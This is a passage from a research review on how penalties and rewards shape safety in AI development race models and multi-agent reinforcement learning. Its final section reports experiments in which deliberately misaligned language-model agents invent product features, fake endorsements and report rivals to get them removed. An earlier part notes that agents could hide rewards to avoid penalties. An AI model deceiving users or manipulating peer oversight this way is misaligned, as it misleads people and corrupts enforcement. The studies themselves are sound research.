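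Results varied widely around these averages. Under one combination of rules in the second set, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81, and under another it lowered them from 0.72 to 0.40. Longer games helped only groups that could chat, so time alone does not seem to be enough. Starting players' money in the shared fund, so that they had to withdraw it, made punishment work better if they could take out any amount, but worse if they had to choose between all and nothing.

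Such combinations are hard to judge by intuition. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict earnings with punishment under new rules, given the earnings without it. In both groups, the average forecast was barely better than guessing the same typical value each time. A statistical model fitted to the first set of games explained 53% of the variation, and none of the 553 people did better.

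## Can penalties for unsafe choices deter risks worth taking?

The welfare comparisons so far were about whether enforcement destroys more welfare than it saves. In a technology race, a risky choice can leave everyone better off because it delivers something valuable sooner. Deterring such a choice lowers welfare even if imposing the penalty uses no resources.

### A race with a shortcut

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to complete $W$ steps of work. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, which they split if they tie. In each round, each developer chooses either SAFE, which costs $c$ and advances them one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and advances them $s$ steps. They also divide a smaller benefit $b$ each round in proportion to their speeds.

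A developer that always chooses the option named UNSAFE has a probability $p$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it chooses UNSAFE half the time, the probability is $p/2$. UNSAFE is an unsafe action in the usual sense only if it lowers the population's expected payoff, and whether it does depends on $p$.

The table gives the average payoff per round of the developer in each row, if both always make the same choice.

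| | Partner SAFE | Partner UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | $\frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c$ |
| **UNSAFE** | $(1-p)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sb}{s+1}\right)$ | $(1-p)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right)$ |

An UNSAFE developer finishes in $W/s$ rounds, so the same prize is worth $s$ times as much per round. Han and colleagues mostly used a prize of 10,000, 100 steps, a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and a speed of 1.5. A SAFE developer then averages 51 points against another SAFE one, but only 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, which takes the prize. The other payoffs fall as the risk rises:

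| Risk $p$ | Both SAFE | Both UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 |

When the risk is 20%, developers choose UNSAFE, which leaves them all better off. At 60%, they would do better if everyone chose SAFE, but a developer with a SAFE partner earns 61 points by choosing UNSAFE and only 51 by choosing SAFE, so UNSAFE spreads. At 90%, SAFE is best for everyone, and developers tend to choose it.

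Two thresholds separate these cases. The prize is so large that the smaller terms barely matter. Without them, a wholly SAFE population does better than a wholly UNSAFE one if $1 > (1-p)s$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

With $s = 1.5$, this is about 0.33. To find which choice spreads when developers copy successful rivals, Han and colleagues in effect compared the two in an evenly split population. SAFE earns more there if

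$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

which is about 0.78. The dilemma therefore runs from 0.33 to 0.78, and only there would more safety help. Below 0.33, the developers gain more from speed than they lose to disasters.

The dilemma covers a wider range when there are more competitors, because a single UNSAFE developer is enough to take the prize from everyone else. With five developers, the range is 0.33 to 0.94.

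The problem reverses in a very long race, where the prize matters less than the income from each round and being overtaken does little harm. With the same benefit and cost, and no chance of getting caught, a wholly UNSAFE population does better than a wholly SAFE one up to a risk of 0.5. But developers who start SAFE and then copy their partner's last move have the advantage over UNSAFE ones once the risk reaches 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the population is therefore too cautious, and penalties for UNSAFE would make it more so.

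### Slowing down UNSAFE developers

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds peers who can change one another's speed in the short race. A punisher always chooses SAFE. After a partner chooses UNSAFE, the punisher lowers that partner's speed by $s_\beta$ and its own by $s_\alpha$, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate.

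If a punishment slows the punisher and the UNSAFE developer by the same amount, and by at least 1.5, both stop and neither gets the prize. Each type then earns almost nothing from the other, so its success depends on how well it does among its own kind. The same comparison decides which choice is best for the population, so punishers have the advantage when the risk is above 0.33 and UNSAFE developers keep it when the risk is lower. Punishment therefore removes the whole dilemma without deterring worthwhile risks, although the punisher has to stop its own work.

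A milder penalty of equal cost removes part of the dilemma. The race between a punisher and an UNSAFE developer then lasts $r = (W - s_\alpha)/(s - s_\alpha)$ rounds, and punishers have the advantage if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s + 2W/r}$$

If both lose 1 unit of speed, the threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.60.

Punishment becomes a problem when it slows the partner a lot and the punisher only a little. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 units of speed to take 1 unit from its partner. The punisher now moves at 0.7 and the UNSAFE developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. At a 20% risk, even a lone punisher averages about 72 points per round, while the UNSAFE developers around it average 62. Punishers can therefore spread, even though a wholly SAFE population earns only 51 points per developer, 17% less than the UNSAFE population it replaced.

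In the earlier two-player game, a few punishers could not establish deterrence because each penalty lowered their own payoff. Here, punishers can recover that loss by winning the race. This gives SAFE developers a reason to penalize UNSAFE rivals, including those whose risks would benefit everyone. The model lets them slow only UNSAFE rivals, but a real competitor could use the same means, such as a cyberattack, against anyone.

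### Speeding up SAFE developers

A rewarder also always chooses SAFE. It raises a SAFE partner's speed by $s_\beta$ and lowers its own by $s_\alpha$. Rewarders have the advantage over UNSAFE developers if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1 + s_\beta - s_\alpha}{3s}$$

If the partner gains only as much speed as the rewarder loses, the reward doesn't help and the threshold stays at 0.78. If the rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to the partner's, the threshold falls to 0.44. But punishment can help even when the punisher loses as much speed as its target.

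As in the two-player game, rewarders lose out to plain SAFE developers, who accept their help and give none. In the dilemma, UNSAFE developers then displace the plain SAFE ones, and rewarders displace the UNSAFE ones, which starts the cycle again. Rewarders are rare at any moment, but they help the population return to SAFE.

Rewards avoid deterring worthwhile risks partly because rewarding cannot sustain itself. When the risk is below 0.33, plain SAFE developers soon replace any rewarders, and UNSAFE developers then replace the plain SAFE ones. Punishers are harder to replace because they lose nothing when everyone chooses SAFE.

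UNSAFE may also no longer be the best outcome once strong rewards exist. If everyone gave up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a peer's, SAFE developers would move at 2.5 and average 126 points per round. UNSAFE developers would average at most 77, even with no risk. A population that stayed in that state would have no reason to take the shortcut.

Under most conditions in the dilemma, punishment reduced UNSAFE choices at least as much as reward did. Reward did better only when it slowed the giver substantially but sped up the recipient far more. When a population included both punishers and rewarders, punishers outcompeted rewarders because they accepted rewards without giving any. The results then closely resembled those for punishment alone, including the loss of worthwhile risks. An institution that wants the gentler effects of reward may therefore have to provide the rewards itself and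 restrain private punishment.

### Penalising only broken promises

A regulator could avoid over-deterrence by penalising UNSAFE only when the risk exceeds 0.33. But it would have to know the risk and the gain in speed beforehand, and early in a technology's development nobody has the data to estimate them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to be subject to penalties. Before a race, two developers can agree to choose SAFE. A developer that breaks the agreement is penalised, while one that never agreed can take risks without penalty.

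The most successful strategy in the dilemma was to offer an agreement, keep it if the partner joined, punish a partner who broke it, and choose UNSAFE against anyone who declined. A developer using this strategy earns the same as a refuser it meets, so refusing brings no advantage. Two developers using it both choose SAFE, which earns them more than mutual UNSAFE only if the risk is above 0.33. If we ignore the small cost of making an agreement, the developers therefore end up making the choice that is best for them, without a regulator needing an estimate of the risk.

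In the simulations, developers who openly took risks dominated when risk was low, and those who kept and enforced agreements took over as risk rose. With the same punishment as before, in which the punisher gives up 0.3 units to make the target lose 1, agreements prevented most of the over-deterrence. When punishment was inefficient, some developers made promises and broke them. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

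Promises are weaker without penalties. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

### How much speed is worth

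The finding that a risk of up to one third is worthwhile depends on averaging payoffs per round. This makes a prize won 1.5 times as fast worth 1.5 times as much, which makes sense if developers go straight on to another race with an equally large prize. If there is only one race, two UNSAFE developers split the same prize as two SAFE ones, but they get it sooner and might lose it. If payoffs are added up over the whole race, using the same numbers, UNSAFE is better for both developers only when the risk is below about 0.6%. Punishment should then deter nearly all the risks that it seemed to deter wrongly.

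A version for human players gives an intermediate figure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a race that lasted nine rounds on average, however fast they moved. The player who got furthest won 100 points. Each player also earned 1 point per round if both chose SAFE and 2 if both chose UNSAFE. Two players who always chose SAFE would average 59 points each, and two who always chose UNSAFE would average 68 if no disaster happened. The extra 9 points justify a risk of disaster of up to about 13%.

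The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and the shortcut was worthwhile for the pair only at 10%. Participants often chose UNSAFE at all three levels, and at least as often at 90% as at 60%. The best predictor of their choice was whether the opponent had just chosen UNSAFE. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of risk levels. But if people mainly react to rivals, they will take bad risks as readily as good ones, and the case for leaving them free to choose is weaker than in the model.

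Language-model agents may not follow the thresholds either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) ran this race with seven models and found no common response to risk. Some models recalled the rules well but made mistakes tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs.

### When bystanders bear the disaster

In all these versions, a disaster destroys the gains of the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues (2019) tried a version in which a SAFE partner loses some or all of its payoff too. They found that neither threshold changed in short races, and concluded that their results hold for shared disasters.

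That test is narrow because it includes little harm to other developers and none to anyone outside the race. A SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one has already lost the prize and earns only 0.6 points per round, so a disaster can reduce its payoff only slightly. When both choose UNSAFE, each is harmed only by its own disaster.

The thresholds change if either developer's disaster wipes out both developers' gains. If the two disasters are independent, two UNSAFE developers keep their gains with probability $(1-p)^2$, and the dilemma occurs when $p$ is between about 0.18 and 0.71. The range of risks worth taking shrinks by almost half. SAFE also spreads at somewhat lower risks than before, because UNSAFE developers now endanger one another.

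Harm to outsiders has a more one-sided effect. Suppose each disaster costs them $H$ times the share of the prize that it costs the developer. Choosing UNSAFE then raises total welfare, outsiders included, only if

$$p < \frac{1 - 1/s}{1 + H}$$

| Outsiders' loss, relative to the developer's | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Equal | 17% |
| 9 times | 3.3% |
| 99 times | 0.33% |

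The upper threshold stays at 78%, because outsiders' losses don't enter any developer's payoff. The dilemma therefore expands to include lower risks, where the original model found none. At a risk of 20%, the cheap, strong punishment that reduced developers' earnings by 17% becomes justified once outsiders lose more than two thirds as much as the developer. Outsiders may also gain from getting the technology sooner, which raises the lower threshold again. But if their gains grow with speed in the same way as the developers', that threshold never exceeds the original 33%.

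Voluntary agreements do worse on this test. They lead developers to the choice that is best for the developers, and anyone who doesn't sign can endanger outsiders without penalty. Even those who sign will choose UNSAFE when they meet someone who hasn't.

In two models from late 2026, a disaster harms all competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of safety, both risk losing all future profits. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm can therefore hold back even if its rival imposes no separate penalty for racing. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since one can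 build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered losses to society.

Gan's model has three AI companies, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, and each wants to arrive first. In an illustrative scenario, they race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, lengthens this period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. The common limit is still set without counting consumers' gains or everyone else's losses.

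These benefits of slower development depend on where the danger comes from. In Gan's scenario, delay gives safety research time to make later systems less dangerous. But if the danger comes only from running existing systems, and is equally high at every level of capability until the end of the period, slower development prolongs exposure and raises the total risk. A penalty for speed would then harm bystanders as well as developers.

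## How do learning agents work out whom to reward or penalise?

In most of the models so far, agents knew in advance which actions to reward or penalise. Learning agents may have to discover this for themselves, which is hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent in the Escape Room gives its partner 2 points for pulling the lever. The giver benefits only if the gift changes the partner's habits, which usually takes many learning updates over many episodes. But the giver's algorithm adds up rewards within one episode, so at first it counts the gift only as a loss of 2 points.

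### Payments that anticipate another agent's learning

In 2020, Yang and colleagues gave each agent a policy and a separate incentive function. The policy chooses the agent's own actions, and the incentive function sets how much it rewards each of the other agents, based on what the agent sees and what the others are doing. Training alternates between updating the policies and updating the incentive functions.

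At the lower level, agent $j$ plays an episode and learns from its own reward plus the payments it received. Its policy parameters move from $\theta^j$ to

$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta f(\tau^j, \theta^j, \eta^{-j})$$

where $\tau^j$ is the record of the episode, $\eta^{-j}$ stands for the other agents' incentive functions, $f$ is the direction that raises $j$'s total reward, and β is the size of the step.

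At the upper level, the agents play another episode with their updated policies. Agent $i$ then adjusts its incentive function $\eta^i$ to raise $J^i - \alpha L$, where $J^i$ is its own expected reward from the environment in the new episode, $L$ is the total it paid out in the previous one, and α is the weight on that cost. The effect of the payments on $J^i$ follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\right)^{T} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$$

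Agent $i$ adjusts its payments to agent $j$ based on how a change in payment alters what $j$ learns and how the resulting change in $j$'s behaviour affects $i$. It therefore pays more for an action if the payment makes the action more common and the action benefits $i$.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest example. Yang and colleagues' payoffs are each 2 points lower than in the earlier two-player game, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Acting unsafely gains the recipient 1 point, so it becomes more likely to act safely if its partner's reward for the safe action is over 1 point higher than for the unsafe one. The partner gains 2 points when the recipient acts safely, so every update raises the partner's reward for safe actions and lowers its reward for unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents both end up acting safely, although the proof ignores the points agents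 lose by giving rewards.

When only one of the two agents could pay, it paid its partner to act safely but acted unsafely itself. As a result, the pair earned about 1 point per round instead of 2, using the earlier game's payoffs.

In the Escape Room, the best possible total is 9 points with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 points with three agents and two pullers. Groups using the method came close to both totals. Independent learners stayed where they were or walked to the closed door, and their totals were negative. Yang and colleagues also gave ordinary learners an extra action that let them give points to others. These agents solved the game in some runs and failed in others, which supports the view that agents have difficulty learning what giving points does, even when they are able to give them.

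In Cleanup, a harder test, agents earn 1 point per apple, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. Each agent would rather collect apples while the other cleans. When two agents had incentive functions, one cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. They earned significantly more than independent learners, who cleaned but then competed for the apples. Their earnings came close to those of a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward.

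For much of training, the rewarding agent distinguished between clearing waste and firing the cleaning beam without hitting any. Late in training, it began to reward misses too. Its partner had stopped missing by then, so the rewarding agent may have forgotten the difference.

The cost weight α needed careful tuning. If it is too high, agents stop giving rewards before they have learned what the rewards achieve, and if it is zero, they may give away points for no purpose. In Cleanup it was 0.0001, so giving away a whole point counted as a loss of only 0.0001 points when an agent adjusted the rewards it gave. The experiment shows that agents can learn to give useful rewards when doing so counts as almost no loss to them, but not that the apple collector would have kept giving them if each point had counted in full.

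### Norms learned from public penalties

An agent could instead learn whom to penalise by watching whom others penalise. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave every agent access to a record of all penalties in the group. The record also included each time an agent could have penalised another but did not, which counted as approval.

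Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that looks at the scene just before such an occasion and estimates the probability Ψ of a penalty. The agent then receives an internal bonus or loss whenever it fires its beam at another agent:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +a & \text{if it fires and } \Psi \geq 0.5 \\ -2a & \text{if it fires and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire} \end{cases}$$

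Agents thus gain by penalising what the group tends to penalise, and lose by penalising anything else. The environment determined who deserved punishment in the foraging game, whereas here the group's behaviour determines it. The designers still supply the motive to punish, so the method avoids second-order free-riding without explaining how agents overcome it.

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents must agree on what work to do and share it out. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster when there is more of it. Half the agents earn double from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow only if agents clean mainly one kind, and cleaning both equally produces none.

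In both games, an agent's colour shows its latest work, and grey usually means it has been eating without working. A first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

Agents with the classifier earned more in both games than independent learners that could fire the same beam. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading colour came to fill more than half of the patches on average. The agents with the classifier fired as often as the independent learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so the gains did not come from less fighting. The two groups differed in whom they hit. Independent learners also have selfish reasons to fire, such as driving a rival away from a berry, and those hits do not teach other agents to work.

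The method amplifies whatever pattern of penalties appears early, so a group can settle on a poor norm. Some groups planted mostly blue berries, which nobody prefers. Switching to red would have doubled the reward per berry for half the agents without lowering it for the rest, but an agent that started replanting would have risked a penalty.

In the Cleanup game, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from penalties they saw themselves. These agents did better than independent learners, but not as well as agents with the public record. The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a fixed period, because otherwise the group's reward rose early and then fell. This may be due to the same kind of forgetting as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, since the record no longer contains examples of violations once nobody breaks a rule.

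### Penalties from partners and from bystanders

An agent can penalise its own partner (direct punishment) or somebody else's (third-party punishment). Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) compared the two in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, using five learning agents that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. After each round, the two partners judged each other, randomly chosen outsiders judged them, or both. Agents decided whether to punish by looking at the pair's latest moves.

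In some populations, agents could also choose their partners by reputation. An agent's public score rose by 1 when it acted safely and by 2 when it punished an unsafe agent. It fell by 1 for an unsafe action and by 3 for punishing a safe agent.

Punishing lost the punisher 10 points and the target 3. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried two bounties for punishing an unsafe agent, 7 points and 12 points:

| Target | Bounty | Punisher | Target's loss | Group |
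|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Unsafe | 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Safe | None | −10 | −3 | −13 |

With the smaller bounty, no population learned to punish, and nearly all agents ended up acting unsafely. Reputation and partner choice did not make up for the 3 points an agent lost by punishing.

With the larger bounty, every population learned to act safely most of the time. By contrast, agents without punishment or partner choice all ended up acting unsafely, even though they could see past moves and reputations. Agents that could choose their partners learned to pick ones who acted safely, but they did not favour punishers in general.

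Populations with both direct and third-party punishment became safe fastest and reached the highest level of safety, but earned the least total reward. Those with third-party punishment alone came next in both speed and level of safety. Populations with only direct punishment earned the most, although about 10% of their actions remained unsafe.

The difference came mainly from agents punishing safe partners by mistake. Under direct punishment, unsafe actions stayed common for about 350 episodes, which probably gave agents enough practice to learn which punishments benefited them and which hurt them. They learned to punish only unsafe partners, and punished less as these became rare. Under third-party punishment, agents became safe so quickly that punishers may have seen too few unsafe actions to learn this. They kept punishing some safe agents, and each time the group lost 13 points. Having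 both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities for such mistakes.

These totals don't count the points needed to fund the bounty. If an institution had to supply them, each punishment of an unsafe agent would lower welfare by 13 points instead of 1. That could narrow direct punishment's lead, because all the punishments that remained under it earned the bounty.

Reputation was useful for choosing partners but harmful for choosing whom to punish. When punishers could see reputations as well as the latest moves, populations returned to unsafe behaviour. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that punishment works better when it responds to what the target has just done. Partner choice slightly raised safety under direct punishment but slowed learning under third-party punishment.

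### Penalties that pay the penaliser

Another way to fund a bounty is to take it from the offender. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021), Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien had each agent choose its own action and, at the same time, an action to penalise. If its partner took the penalised action, the penalty moved from the partner's payoff to the agent's. This transfer left the population's total payoff unchanged, and an agent that guessed wrong lost nothing.

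In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a penalty of 2 points, pairs consistently learned to act safely after about 500 rounds, whereas some pairs of independent learners ended up both defecting. Schmid and colleagues then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game. More than 90% of agents contributed when penalties were available, compared with a small and unstable share without them.

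The researchers used very high penalties in the larger groups. With 64 agents, a player gained about 0.97 points by keeping its contribution, while penalties went up to 160 points, roughly 165 times that gain.

The rule also rewards an agent for penalising good behaviour. If two agents act safely and both name the unsafe action, no penalty applies. But either could earn 2 points every round by naming the safe action instead, which would give its partner a reason to stop acting safely. In the group of 64, about 50 agents contributed and penalised those who did not, about 10 contributed but penalised other contributors, and about 4 kept their contribution and penalised contributors. Schmid and colleagues analysed the Prisoner's Dilemma and found no stable equilibrium. They suggest that learning settled because agents gradually stopped exploring, so agents that kept exploring might not stay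 safe.

### Giving up on penalties that do not work

A penalty wastes points if its target never changes. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, published a method in May 2026 that reduces punishment when it fails. It has three steps:

1. Before learning how to play, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would do most damage to its own reward. The network gives each action a probability. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
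2. The agent divides time into periods and checks whether the other agent's defections fall after punishment. It punishes with probability $p = 1 - k/n$, where $k$ of the last $n$ checks found that punishment had not worked. If 3 checks out of 10 failed, for example, it punishes 70% of defections.
3. It scales the penalty, and its own cost, to the harm. The most damaging action receives the full penalty and milder ones receive a fraction.

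These rules determine when the agent punishes, so it cannot skip punishment to save its own points. This matters for Tang and colleagues' proof that agents learn to contribute in a public goods game. With five players and a pool that triples in value, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.6, a loss of 0.4. If each of the other four players takes δ from anyone who does not contribute, contributing earns more when $4\delta > 0.4$, or δ > 0.1. The cost of punishing does not affect this threshold, since a player bears it whether or not it contributes. In simulations, however, the cost did affect the outcome. A penalty of 0.3 worked at every cost up to 1.4, but a penalty of 0.2 worked only at costs up to 0.4.

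Tang and colleagues also used four games that unfold over time. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives all four agents 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. In the stag hunt, at least two agents must hunt together to win a large shared reward, while an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point. The last game, a variant of the foraging game, has 12 agents, some of which can take forbidden berries worth 4 points. Taking them permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1, so much of the harm falls on others.

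Independent learners could punish in these games but did not learn to use punishment effectively. They took each other's coins, left much of the snow uncleared, hunted hares and kept eating the forbidden berries. The new method solved all four problems. The table shows the group's reward from the environment, averaged over five runs, for the full method and two altered versions.

| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
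|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Punishes every defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
| Untrained prediction network | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |

Nearly all the difference came from knowing whom to punish. Reducing punishment when it failed had little effect, because the other agents in these runs responded to penalties. The adjustment helped against scripted opponents that always defected. The full method punished them less over time, while the version without the adjustment kept giving up reward to punish them.

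Tang and colleagues also tested a classifier method related to that of Vinitsky and colleagues. In the Coin Game, both agents learned to punish every action, apparently to collect the internal bonus for following the group, and stopped picking up coins. That bonus may not mean much when the group has only two members.

The method uses a narrow definition of harm, because each agent treats anything that lowers its own reward as a defection. In these games, that definition matched the group's interest. In other settings, an agent might punish a competitor for a useful action that happened to leave the punisher worse off.

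### Incentives that adjust to changing rewards

All the methods so far depend on the size of rewards. A penalty of 3 points may deter an action that gains 1, but it will fail if every reward in the environment becomes ten times larger, even though the dilemma is the same. Rewards could change in this way when a system moves from simulation to real use, or when demand changes. The method Altmann and colleagues published in January 2026 sets no fixed incentive.

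When an agent $i$ does at least as well as it expected, it tells its neighbours its latest reward $u_i$. A neighbour $j$ compares this with its own average reward $\bar u_j$ over the current stretch of training and replies with the difference. With two agents, both then adjust the rewards they learn from:

$$\Delta = \bar u_j - u_i, \qquad u_i' = u_i + \Delta, \qquad u_j' = u_j - \Delta$$

In the two-player game, suppose one agent repeatedly acts unsafely against a safe partner. It earns 2 points and the partner averages −1, so the reply is −1 − 2 = −3. The unsafe agent then learns from a reward of −1, and its partner from a reward of 2. The exchange has swapped their payoffs:

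| Actor's reward after the exchange | Partner acts safely | Partner acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor acts safely** | 1 | 2 |
| **Actor acts unsafely** | −1 | 0 |

Acting safely is now better by 2 points whatever the partner does. It remains better if all rewards double or all rise by the same amount.

The swap is complete only when exploitation is persistent. If the partner has usually been treated well and averages 1 point, it replies to a single unsafe action with 1 − 2 = −1, which leaves the unsafe agent with 1 point, the same as if it had acted safely. An occasional unsafe action therefore brings no net gain or loss. Altmann and colleagues compared rewards with averages so that one unlucky round would not trigger a large penalty.

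The method was tested in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest, where 12 agents must leave enough apples for more to grow. With stable rewards, it performed about as well as an earlier method in which agents exchange a token worth 1 point. The rewards were then changed during training in four ways. In one, they grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to less than 2% of it.

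Steady growth, shrinkage or sudden jumps in rewards barely affected the new method. When rewards rose and fell in waves, cooperation dipped briefly each time they came close to zero. The fixed token usually failed, sometimes leaving agents less cooperative than independent learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least 1 point to remove the fear of being exploited, so doubling the rewards makes the fixed token too small. Yang and colleagues' learned payments remained effective in the four-agent Coin Game but became less effective in the other three games, so learning the size of an incentive does not guarantee that it will keep up with change.

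Changes to the rewards did not affect the independent learners, because they rescaled their rewards during training. They still cooperated less than agents using the new method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two-agent Coin Game, the new method was the only incentive method that did better than independent learning once rewards changed.

### Access to other agents and the cost of incentives

The methods differ in how much agents must know about one another, and these requirements limit where designers could use them. For example, companies may be unwilling to reveal how their agents learn or what rewards they receive. The published scores also differ in how they account for what agents give up to reward or penalise others.

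| Method | What an agent needs from others | Incentives in the reported returns |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Their learning updates, or enough information to estimate them | Left out |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A public record of penalties | Losses from penalties included, internal bonus left out |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Their latest moves, and sometimes reputations | Costs, losses and bounties included |
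| Schmid and colleagues | In large groups, the share that contributed last round | Included, but they cancel out |
| Tang and colleagues | Their actions | Left out |
| Altmann and colleagues | Truthful reports about their rewards | Left out |

Yang and colleagues' agents do not need direct access to one another's networks. In a decentralised version, each agent estimated the others' policies from their behaviour and simulated how a payment would change those policies. These agents solved the Escape Room more slowly. They still had to know the others' observations and rewards, as well as the fact that the others learned by reinforcement. Leaving payments out of the score makes the giver look better off than it is, but does not change the group's total, because the payments cancel out.

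The omission matters more for Tang and colleagues, because a full punishment in their foraging game takes 0.7 points from the punisher and 0.7 from the target. If all 11 other agents saw an agent eat a forbidden berry and fully punished that agent, the group would lose 15.4 points that do not appear in the published totals. Agents that have learned to avoid penalties rarely cause such losses, so the omission should affect early training most.

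In Altmann and colleagues' method, the exchange balances only between two agents. With several neighbours, the unsafe agent adds only the lowest reply to its reward, while each neighbour receives separate compensation. An agent that exploits two neighbours equally might lose 3 points while each neighbour gains 3, which raises the total by 3 points. The exchange can still guide learning, but the agents could use real money only if somebody covered the difference.

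The method also depends on honest reporting. An agent that acts unsafely and never reports its reward avoids the penalty. Altmann and colleagues argue that it gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but in their two-player example it keeps the whole gain from acting unsafely. An agent that does report can be penalised by a single neighbour, whether that neighbour is honest or understates its own average. If the neighbour understates its average, the formula also raises that neighbour's reward by the amount of the penalty.

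## Do language-model agents behave more safely when peers can penalise them?

A penalty from peers can make a group of language-model agents safer by deterring unsafe actions, or simply by taking the worst agents out of the group. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments mainly measure the second effect. They gave agents a written list of norms and let them report one another, and a reported agent could lose its place and all later reward. The experiments used three settings:

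| Setting | Agent's task | Reward per round | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Write a post advertising a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a randomly chosen rival | 1 point for winning a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies |
| Fishery | Take up to 100 fish from a shared lake | Fish caught | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

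Runs had up to 64 agents and lasted up to 15 rounds. Agents could see who had lost their place, but not who had reported them.

Half the agents in each population were misaligned. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt trained these agents on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings, and the other half on good advice and secure code. In three other versions, they used prompts instead. In one, they told the agents to win at all costs. In a second, they also hinted that the agents could use reports to get rid of rivals, and in the third, they told them outright to do so.

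All the agents had read the norms and a warning that a report could get them banned. The misaligned agents still broke the norms far more often than the others, for example by inventing product features or user endorsements. In a mixed sample of transcripts, an AI judge found at least one violation by 38% of the social-media agents, 62% of the chatbots and 70% of the fishers. If half of the sampled fishers were misaligned, as in the full populations, at least 40% of the aligned ones must have broken a norm too.

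Violations continued despite the norms and the threat of removal, but these figures don't show how many violations were prevented. Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports, but had no condition in which agents read the norms and could not report anyone. They also measured which agents lost their places, not how enforcement changed the agents' votes, wins or catches.

The rules of the games give some idea of how removing an agent affects welfare. In the social-media setting, removing an agent mostly moves its votes to rivals, so any benefit goes to the users. In the fishery, removal could raise the agents' total reward by preserving the fish stock. The lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, and three agents each taking their maximum would catch more than that.

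### How false reports arise

In the simplest version, every report led to immediate removal. Agents had a reason to punish too much, because reporting could eliminate a competitor and did not lower the reporter's own payoff. In the earlier models, punishing did lower the punisher's payoff, so peers punished too little.

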